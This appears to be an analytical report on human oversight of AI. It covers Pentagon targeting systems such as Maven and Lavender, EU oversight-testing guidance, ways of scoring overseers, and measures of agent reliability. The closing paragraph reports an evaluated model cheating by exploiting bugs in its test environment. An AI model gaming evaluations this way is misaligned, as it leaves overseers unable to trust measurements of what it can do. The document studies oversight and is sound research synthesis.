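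Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the directive's last revision, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the new one because he trusted the military to prioritise reliability. He still wanted Congress to require human judgement by law. Soldiers have a strong reason to reject weapons that miss or might kill them, but that incentive did not prevent the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. It is also weaker for mistakes that kill foreign civilians, which the force responsible may never discover.

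### What the auditors found

In June 2025, GAO found that 79 major Pentagon weapons programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first usable capability, up from 10 years in 2019. Programme managers often blame delays on problems discovered in testing. However, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), published that December, attributes most of the delay to earlier decisions. Programmes start with unrealistic plans, including optimistic assumptions about how well the weapon will do in tests. Tests then expose problems, and fixing them causes delays.

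GAO wanted the Pentagon to change how it tests weapons without testing them less. It recommended involving testers when a programme is first planned, testing in repeated cycles, using digital models of the weapon and asking the troops who will use it for feedback throughout. Pentagon policies for the programmes that receive most of the money largely omitted these practices. Of GAO's 13 recommendations, the Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

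These findings suggest that cutting the test office will save less time than Hegseth hoped, because the faults remain and may cost more to repair later. But the auditors mostly examined conventional weapons such as aircraft, and developers can usually repair software faster.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. The programme was also meant to speed up adoption by building trust, which the Pentagon's 2022 plan said would overcome hesitation. But the office running it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

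Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's account of the findings, adds that a council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed the gap on other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. By April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were incomplete. The decline began before the January strategy and, in the council's case, before Hegseth took office, so the preference for speed can't explain all of it.

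GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI system each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four said none of the requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI principles, and four had not identified any operational risks. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. Bot Mutiny reports that the Air Force said it could not get enough information about the data or algorithms in suppliers' proprietary models. The Marine Corps said the tools for responsible AI did not work on classified networks.

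The answers date from the summer of 2025, before the AI strategy, and ten systems can't represent the 378 or more that the Pentagon uses. But the answers show that some offices lacked basic information about oversight even before the pressure for speed increased. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the office's staffing needs, but officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

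### How accurate is Maven?

Bloomberg published the one widely quoted figure for Maven's accuracy in February 2024. It reported that people in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow.

Those numbers need caution because they concern one kind of target and software that is now almost three years old. The Pentagon has not published the test behind them, so outsiders don't know which images it used or how often Maven mistook something else for a tank. Recognising a tank is also much easier than establishing that a building is a lawful target. The drop in accuracy in snow is perhaps the most useful result, because it helps an overseer know when to be suspicious.

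A machine that is worse than its operators may still help them, depending on how they use it. Suppose that the 60 and 84 per cent are the shares of real tanks that Maven and an analyst find, and that they miss different tanks at random:

| Who examines the images | Share of tanks found |
|---|---|
| Maven alone | 60% |
| Analyst alone | 84% |
| Both examine every image | 94% |
| Analyst examines only what Maven flags | 50% |

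Maven can catch tanks that the analyst misses, as long as the analyst still looks at all the imagery. If the analyst checks only Maven's suggestions, the team misses every tank that Maven missed, plus some that Maven found but the analyst wrongly rejected. Checking only the suggestions saves much more time, so pressure for speed favours it. Smoke or camouflage would probably fool both Maven and the analyst, which would make Maven less valuable as a second check.

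### Minutes per target

The 2024 Bloomberg report also described a targeting specialist who could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven (45 seconds each), compared with 30 without it (two minutes each).

The Iran campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began at the end of February 2026. NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. Neither the number of targets that AI proposed nor the number that people rejected is public.

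Suppose each attack had one target, and people reviewed all 1,000 during those 24 hours. The time available for each depends on how many reviewers were at work:

time per target = reviewers at work × 1,440 minutes ÷ (1,000 targets × reviewers per target)

| Reviewers at work at any one time | One person checks each target | Two people check each target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 0.7 minutes |
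| 10 | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 36 minutes |

The middle row shows a team of 20, like the one in the Army exercises, working in two 12-hour shifts. If the software suggested three targets for every one attacked, a single reviewer would have about five minutes for each suggestion instead of 14. That might be enough to confirm that a picture shows a missile launcher, but not to find out who has been using a building.

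The real figures could be much better, because armed forces prepare target lists long before a war and people may have spent weeks on many of those 1,000 targets. The figures could also be worse if planners had to divide their time between choosing weapons, arranging aircraft and checking for civilians. More time helps only if reviewers have independent information to check the database against, because they can't discover that it is out of date by rereading it.

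### The school strike and Lavender

Early in the campaign, US forces mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school. NOTUS says the building was labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The strike drew attention to the military's use of AI, but public reporting has not established that AI selected the school, that a more accurate model would have prevented the mistake, or that anyone skipped a test.

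If outdated data was the cause, a test of the AI alone might well have missed the problem. A model can summarise a database perfectly and still recommend a school as a target because the database lists it as a barracks. The directive's requirement for realistic tests of the whole system would be more relevant, if it applied to the targeting software. A simple rule, such as requiring a recent image of every building before an attack, might help even more. Human analysts made mistakes with old records long before AI, but AI may speed up targeting, and a planner who approves more targets an hour can act on more old records before anyone corrects them.

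The most detailed public account of what hurried review might look like concerns Israel's Lavender system, though much of it is disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

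The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The dispute is therefore over what Lavender does and how officers reviewed its output. Outsiders can't examine the system's records to find out who is right.

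The officers said the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that about 90 per cent were correct, and then approved wide use of the system without requiring officers to check its reasons. A sample of 300 would put the true figure between about 87 and 93 per cent, so the test was reasonably precise. It implied that about 3,700 of 37,000 people had been wrongly marked. If the officers' account is accurate, it shows how commanders can use reliability evidence as a reason to check less, even when that evidence shows that checking is necessary.

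Reviews could have lasted longer than 20 seconds even with so many names. Spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 people would take about 6,200 hours, which 26 analysts could work in a month of eight-hour days. An army could find 26 analysts if it considered the task important enough. Ten minutes may still be far too short to decide whether to kill someone, but the calculation shows that short reviews can result from a commander's priorities as well as from the machine's speed.

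### What would settle the question

The public record shows that the Pentagon reduced independent test oversight, gave officials power to waive requirements and left much of its Responsible AI work unfinished. It does not show how this affected accuracy in Iran. The campaign began about seven weeks after the January strategy and three months before Memorandum 11, and Maven dates from 2017, so the software and procedures in use were probably mostly older than the strategy. The lack of a public accuracy record is also longstanding. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials would not say which weapons had gone through senior review, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still called the department "largely unforthcoming".

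To find out whether speed has weakened human control, an investigator would need:

- detection and false-alarm rates for each version of the software, separated by type of target, sensor and weather;
- logs showing how long people spent on each recommendation, what else they consulted and how often they rejected it;
- the age of the intelligence behind each target;
- every waiver from the Barrier Removal Board, with the test or approval it replaced;
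- investigations of mistaken strikes and near misses, including ones that began with complaints from outside the military.

Mistaken strikes alone would be a poor measure. Suppose the true rate of mistakes doubled from 1 in 1,000 strikes to 2 in 1,000. An investigator would need about 23,500 strikes before the change and as many after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and would have to know about every mistake. The military could detect a change much sooner by planting known errors among the recommendations and checking the logs to see how many were caught. With about 80 planted errors in each period, it would have the same chance of detecting a fall in the share caught from 80 to 60 per cent. It could do this in exercises, with no risk to anyone.

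Publishing some of these records would help an enemy. If Iran knew that a model failed in snow or under a certain kind of netting, it could exploit the weakness. But the Pentagon could give the details to congressional committees and auditors with security clearances, and publish only totals, such as the number of waivers and the share of recommendations that people rejected. The Senate bill would require the Pentagon to report some test results and incidents to Congress. NOTUS describes these requirements as applying to autonomous weapons, however, so they might not cover software like Maven, which recommends targets for a person to approve.

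## Can human oversight itself be held to a standard?

An army could test the people who approve targets, as well as its software, by planting errors among the software's recommendations. Few AI rules require testing people along with the software, though regulators in some other fields have long expected it. Nuclear plant designers and medical device companies test people and machines together because a control panel or an infusion pump can work as designed and still lead someone to make a fatal mistake.

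### Control rooms and medical devices

In the United States, a company with a new design for a nuclear control room has to show that crews can run the plant safely from it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews the evidence using a guide called NUREG-0711. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) sets out a method for the most demanding test, in which crews work through normal operations, instrument failures and accidents on a full-scale simulator.

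The crews should resemble the people who will run the plant, which rules out the designers and hand-picked experts. Evaluators record what happens to the simulated plant, how well the crew performs its tasks, what it understands about the situation and how hard it has to work. They decide beforehand which measures determine a pass. After a simulated coolant leak, for example, the crew might have to start a pump within the time that the plant's safety analysis allows. If a crew fails one of these measures, the company has to resolve the problem before it can call the design validated.

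In its inspection procedure for simulators, the NRC treats this validation as the key activity in establishing the design of the operating consoles. Inspectors also check how closely the simulator's panels, controls and labels match the real ones, because success on a different panel would be little evidence of success on the real one.

The FDA's 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, describes a smaller test. The maker of an infusion pump first lists the critical tasks, those that could seriously harm someone if a user did them wrongly or not at all. It then watches at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients, perform those tasks with the final design in realistic conditions. The guidance sets no pass mark, but the maker has to find out why each serious mistake happened, then change the design or explain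 why the remaining risk is acceptable.

A test with 15 people is enough to expose most design faults but too small to measure how often users make mistakes. If all 15 perform a task correctly, the maker can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 18 per cent of users would fail at it.

AI oversight is harder to test than either of these. Evaluators in a simulator know what is wrong with the plant because they caused the fault, whereas experts may disagree about whether an AI's assessment of a job applicant was wrong. Control rooms also rarely change, while a software company may replace its model several times a year.

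### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists and experiments as ways an auditor could check compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight. With a checklist, the auditor confirms that the overseer has been trained on the system's limits, knows about the tendency to trust AI too much and has a stop button. This is cheap, but an overseer who meets all these requirements could still miss every error the system makes.

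In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers count how many faulty outputs they notice and how many they correct properly. Researchers can also compare interfaces or working conditions. Such experiments sometimes show that an apparent safeguard does harm. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, describes a 2021 study of 220 clinicians. They chose antidepressants for fictional patients, sometimes with a machine's recommendation. When a recommendation was wrong but came with an easily understood explanation, clinicians chose the right treatment less often. An auditor using a checklist would probably have counted the explanation in the system's favour.

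Experiments can be small. In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated about 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 45 per cent when it was wrong.

Still, someone has to design the study and interpret the results, and a small company may have nobody trained to do so. Langer and colleagues add that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that it is unclear whether a company should repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if its result is unclear. But a checklist can give a clear result even when the overseer catches no errors. It would make more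 sense to require an experiment when errors could do serious harm and are hard to see.

Walter (2023) would go further and use human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in that specific case. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine supports testing and cites evidence for and against human oversight. Child welfare experts in the UK corrected bad algorithmic advice, but participants in an experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. Because the results are mixed, a regulator can't assume that oversight works or that it fails.

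### What European guidance asks for

A tester first needs to know who is supposed to notice what. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a template for recording this. They separate the task, such as finding bleeding on head scans, from its oversight, which they divide into layers. A radiologist who corrects one report is doing real-time oversight. Staff who look for a decline in performance over several weeks and have the program retrained are doing systemic oversight, while a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. In each layer, people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene if necessary.

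Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, writing down everyone's role was enough to show, without an experiment, that two overseers might each leave the checking to the other. But the template can't show whether the radiologist will notice a missed bleed. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, and a description alone can't establish that.

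They also distinguish between taking over when an AI fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to get better results than the person or the AI could alone. A standard has to specify which of these it tests, because a driver who takes the wheel promptly when an alarm sounds may be poor at noticing mistakes without one.

The EDPS recommends regular outside audits of the people overseeing an AI system as well as the system itself. Auditors would look at how much operators rely on the system's output, whether they have time to intervene and whether their employer lets them disagree with it. They would also examine whether operators should record their own judgement before seeing the system's. The EDPS also suggests "awareness checkpoints", short tasks such as simulated anomalies that make operators re-engage with the system and show how alert they are.

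Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), proposes a more specific method in its non-binding guide to Article 14. Providers would build a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs. An insulin system, for example, might propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor would have to spot it and enter the right one. Employers would use the mode before launch and in training. AESIA restricts it to test environments, because a planted error in live use might cause a real one. The guide does not specify how many errors to plant or what share people should catch.

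The European standard on oversight might fill that gap, but it is still in preparation. DIN (2026), the German standards body, published a draft on August 7 and took comments until October 7. According to BSI, its British counterpart, the draft is not specific to any sector and contains requirements and guidance mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. AESIA's guide still refers readers to another part of the same series for oversight, but in a May 2026 draft from the European body CEN, that part covers only logging. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), closed for comments in February 2026.

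A standard that covers every sector can hardly require human overseers to catch the same share of errors in AI systems that control insulin pumps as in those that screen job applications. It could instead require each provider to choose a measure of oversight, justify a minimum score and report the result.

### Does it help to warn people?

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that this focus on awareness and on providers does not adequately address the causes of the bias. Those causes include the system's design and the conditions in which people use it, and employers control many of those conditions.

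The EDPS gives two examples of oversight problems that awareness of automation bias can't fix. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to decide how much help each unemployed person should get. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, many staff sent out automated debt notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

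The Act does address some causes, so the criticism is slightly too strong if it implies otherwise. Article 14 requires an interface that makes effective oversight possible, and another article requires employers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the Act sets no limit on workload, and an inspector would find it much easier to confirm that a company gave a warning than to judge whether its staff had enough time.

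An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre offers some evidence about warnings. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had performed well.

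About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

People were equally likely to follow the fair AI and the generic one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

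In a conference summary, however, Gaudeul and colleagues report that people followed the AI's advice in 55 per cent of cases, so they were not obeying it blindly. Choosing between the two applicants at random would have matched the advice about half the time. The problem was that people followed the discriminatory AI at least as often as the fair one.

Participants may also have had a financial reason to ignore the warning. In the researchers' checks, the generic models predicted performance correctly about 91 per cent of the time and the fair ones about 85 per cent, so the pay scheme rewarded people for using the more discriminatory advice. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether people can recognise discrimination, but it may be a realistic test of whether they will act on it. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view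 of fairness.

Discrimination is also hard to see in a single decision, because a man chosen over a woman may be the better candidate. A tester could plant pairs of applications that differ only in gender, spread them among different reviewers, and compare the results. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the experiment, recommends continuously monitoring outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own possible biases.

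### How to score an overseer

People often judge oversight by how often the overseer agrees with the machine. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) sees this as a reason to question how independent their judgement was, but we can't tell from the agreement rate alone. Suppose a tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. An officer who overrules exactly those 50 agrees with it 95 per cent of the time, but so does an officer who overrules 50 cases at random and would catch only two or three of the errors.

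Psychologists score such tasks with signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues also apply to monitoring AI. The "signal" is a wrong output. Rejecting a wrong output is a hit, and accepting one is a miss. Rejecting a correct output is a false alarm. Accepting a correct output is confusingly called a "correct rejection", because the overseer has rejected the idea that something is wrong.

The hit rate is the same as the catch rate, but it can't show skill by itself, since anyone can catch every error by rejecting everything. Signal detection theory therefore separates sensitivity, how well people tell wrong outputs from right ones, from bias, how readily they reject outputs of either kind. (This is not the same as automation bias, though a person with automation bias will usually be slow to reject.)

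In the standard model, every output gives the overseer some evidence that it is wrong. Wrong outputs give more on average, but the amounts form two overlapping bell curves, one for wrong outputs and one for right ones. The overseer rejects anything above a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the peaks of the curves, and bias, written *c*, is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between them:

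*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. A positive *c* means the overseer leans toward approving, and a negative *c* means they lean toward rejecting.

Suppose three overseers each review 500 outputs, of which 50 contain planted errors:

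| | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 of 50 (80%) | 45 of 450 (10%) | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 47 of 50 (94%) | 128 of 450 (28%) | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Cara | 40 of 50 (80%) | 9 of 450 (2%) | 2.9 | 0.6 |

Ben catches more errors than Ana only because he rejects more of everything. He is no better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. Cara catches as many errors as Ana but rejects far fewer correct outputs, so she has the best judgement of the three. An employer could get Ana to catch more errors by telling her to be more suspicious, but she would then reject more correct outputs too. To make her judgement as good as Cara's, the employer would probably have to give her better information or training, or more time.

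Ana's score of 80 per cent is also uncertain because the sample is small. She caught 40 of 50 errors, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 67 to 89 per cent, so she might miss as many as one error in three or as few as one in nine. If she had caught 160 of 200, the interval would be narrower, from about 74 to 85 per cent.

A pass mark has to allow for this uncertainty. Suppose a rule requires a catch rate above 70 per cent and allows a 5 per cent chance of passing someone whose true rate is exactly 70. An overseer would have to catch at least 41 of 50 errors, so Ana would fail by one. Someone with a true catch rate of 80 per cent would pass only about 44 per cent of the time, so a short test, as with machines, fails many overseers who are good enough.

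If one output in 20 contains a planted error, a longer test with 50 errors requires 1,000 outputs, which would take Ana 33 hours at two minutes each. Planting the same 50 errors in her ordinary work would add less than two hours.

### Reliability, review and cost together

An organisation that uses AI needs to know what people and AI achieve together and how much human work that takes. READY, a proposal from the AI data company Scale AI, measures both. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) start with a required level of reliability, then look for the cheapest way to reach it by sending some of an AI agent's work to people.

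They tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave an answer and stated how confident it was. Answers above a confidence threshold went through automatically, and people were supposed to review the rest. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

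The researchers chose each system's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half, so that they could not adjust it to fit the results. A system qualified only if the low end of its estimated reliability met the target, which they set at 76 per cent in the main comparison. Two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own needed very different amounts of review:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
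|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of cases for review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate that would still qualify | 80.5% | 67.7% |

Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. Per 1,000 cases, it would send 96 fewer to reviewers, saving 16 hours if each review takes ten minutes. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, too few to separate correct answers from wrong ones, so it could qualify only if people reviewed every case.

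But Chatrath and colleagues assumed, without testing any reviewers, that people would resolve 90 per cent of the cases sent to them. If they resolved only 70 per cent, Sonnet 5 would still qualify but GPT-5.4 would not. The 90 per cent figure may be optimistic, because the cases an AI is unsure about are often difficult for people too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which used such cases, people accepted most of the AI's wrong suggestions.

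Reviewers also never see the AI's confident mistakes. The published figures for Sonnet 5 imply that about 11 of every 100 answers would be wrong and go through without review. The arrangement could meet its target even though nobody would control those answers.

A company could fix both weaknesses. It could plant errors to measure how often its reviewers catch them, and Chatrath and colleagues advise using the low end of any such estimate, to be cautious. The company could also send reviewers a random sample of confident answers. READY's main advantage is that it makes the human part of the calculation explicit, so a regulator can ask where the 90 per cent figure came from.

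### Would the test match real work?

People who know they are taking a test will probably try harder. They may also do better because tests contain more errors than real work. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. A realistic test therefore needs errors to be nearly as rare as they are in real work, which makes it much longer.

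Workload has a similar effect. In a workshop for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, and found this frustrating and ineffective. A test that allowed five minutes per answer would show what those experts are capable of, but it wouldn't show how well they would check grades in a job that allowed only 15 seconds.

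For these reasons, an announced test is better at revealing bad oversight than at proving good oversight. People who miss half the errors when they are rested, alert and expecting them are unlikely to do better during normal work. If they catch 90 per cent, the employer still needs evidence from normal work. Airports get it by planting images of fake weapons during real shifts. A benefits office could do the same with fictional claims, provided its software blocked any resulting payments. In a hospital, a planted error that went unnoticed could hurt someone, so AESIA's restriction to test environments makes more sense there.

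Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Suppose 40 of 50 planted errors are obvious and ten are subtle, and the overseer catches 38 of the obvious ones and two of the subtle ones, or 80 per cent overall. If only a fifth of the AI's real errors are obvious, and the overseer catches each kind at the same rate as before, they would catch 35 per cent of the real errors.

Testers can reduce this problem by using mistakes the system has actually made and reporting the results separately for each type. But the mistakes on record are only the ones somebody noticed. To find the others, an expert would have to recheck a random sample of outputs the overseer approved. Even that would not show how the overseer would handle a failure that has not happened yet.

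The duty might also turn into paperwork. AESIA lists 32 items of documentation that could help show compliance with Article 14. They include a manual describing the forced error mode, but no record of how many errors people caught. A company could produce all 32 without learning whether its overseers are effective. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why it was the best available.

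Requiring a score would be an improvement, but companies can manipulate scores. A company judged only on the share of errors its staff catch could plant obvious errors or tell staff to reject anything doubtful. A useful report would therefore also include the false-alarm rate, where the errors came from, how difficult they were to spot, and how long people had for each case.

Small organisations will struggle to collect enough data. A clinic that planted ten errors and caught eight could conclude only that its true catch rate was between 49 and 94 per cent. The provider is better placed to run the main experiment, as medical device makers do, and clinics using the same system could pool their results. Twenty clinics that each planted ten errors would have 200 between them, enough to estimate the average catch rate fairly precisely, but that average could be high even if nobody at one of the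 clinics was checking.

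## Can the standards keep up with AI agents and frontier models?

By the time twenty clinics had pooled their results, the company might have replaced the model they tested. The problem is worse for AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and running code or changing a customer's booking. Companies build agents on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available, and replace those models every few months.

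Agents are also harder to rely on because they take many steps. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of being right, and a single mistake ruins the result. The agent would complete 37 per cent of its tasks correctly. To complete 95 per cent correctly, it could make only about one mistake in 2,000 steps. This calculation is pessimistic because real agents often notice and repair their own mistakes, but they can't easily take back a payment or an email to a customer.

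People also can't read everything that agents produce. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four coding sessions at once and checks in when needed. He goes back to reviewing the agent's work item by item only when it affects other teams.

### What average accuracy hides

Developers usually report an agent's average success rate on a set of tasks, with one attempt at each. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow a broader set of measures from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries:

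- consistency: whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task;
- robustness: whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the instruction, a tool fails or the data arrives in a different format;
- predictability: whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong;
- safety: how often it breaks a rule, and how much harm that does.

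If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, its consistency on that task is:

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

Take two agents that are both right 90 per cent of the time. One succeeds nine times out of ten at every task, so it scores 0.64. The other always succeeds at 90 per cent of the tasks and always fails at the rest, so it scores 1. An overseer can learn which tasks to keep away from the second agent, provided its failures have something recognisable in common. With the first agent, any task might go wrong. (An agent that always fails also scores 1, so consistency is useful only alongside accuracy.)

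The Princeton researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general research tasks and simulated airline customer service. They ran each task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, altered data formats and tools that sometimes failed. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. It rose moderately in customer service and barely at all on the research tasks. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded.

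The results on confidence matter most for human review. Newer models are better calibrated, so the answers they give with 80 per cent confidence are right closer to 80 per cent of the time. But on the research tasks they had not become noticeably better at assigning more confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, and some of the newest were worse. An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time and gives every answer 80 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check. Arrangements like READY, which send low-confidence answers to people, depend on models assigning less confidence to wrong answers, and this ability improved less than calibration did.

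Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent would still have an excellent average. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task as well as the final result. An agent might issue the correct refund after looking through another customer's records. For agents that act on the outside world or keep a memory, the review adds recoverability and governability to the list.

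Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and companies have since released newer models than the ones tested. Earlier researchers had also found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline benchmark tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. Nearly all the agents seemed more predictable on those 26 than on the full set, because a faulty answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident.

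The Princeton team wants reliability requirements to rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant if a person approves its work, but unacceptable if it acts on its own.

### A coin flip on a 27-hour task

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of task they can complete. It times skilled people on software tasks, or estimates how long they would take, then fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The time horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the agent can run unattended.

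*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. But these horizons are measured at 50 per cent success, and work that an agent gets wrong half the time still needs supervision. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the horizon at 80 per cent success was roughly a fifth as long as at 50 per cent.

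METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The shape of the curve still allows a rough guess. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, a curve that makes the 80 per cent horizon one-fifth as long is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^0.86)

For an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours, this gives:

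| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 90% | 47 minutes |
| 95% | 20 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes |

The last three rows are extrapolations and could be far off, but they show how an agent with a headline figure of ten hours can still need checking on a 20-minute job.

The average also hides how consistent an agent can be on individual tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learned which tasks fell into each group could use the agent more safely than its average suggests.

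The time horizons are imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR's work is therefore better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of what any one agent can do.

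Agents can also pass tests without doing the work. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating, such as exploiting bugs in the test environment, at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated those attempts.

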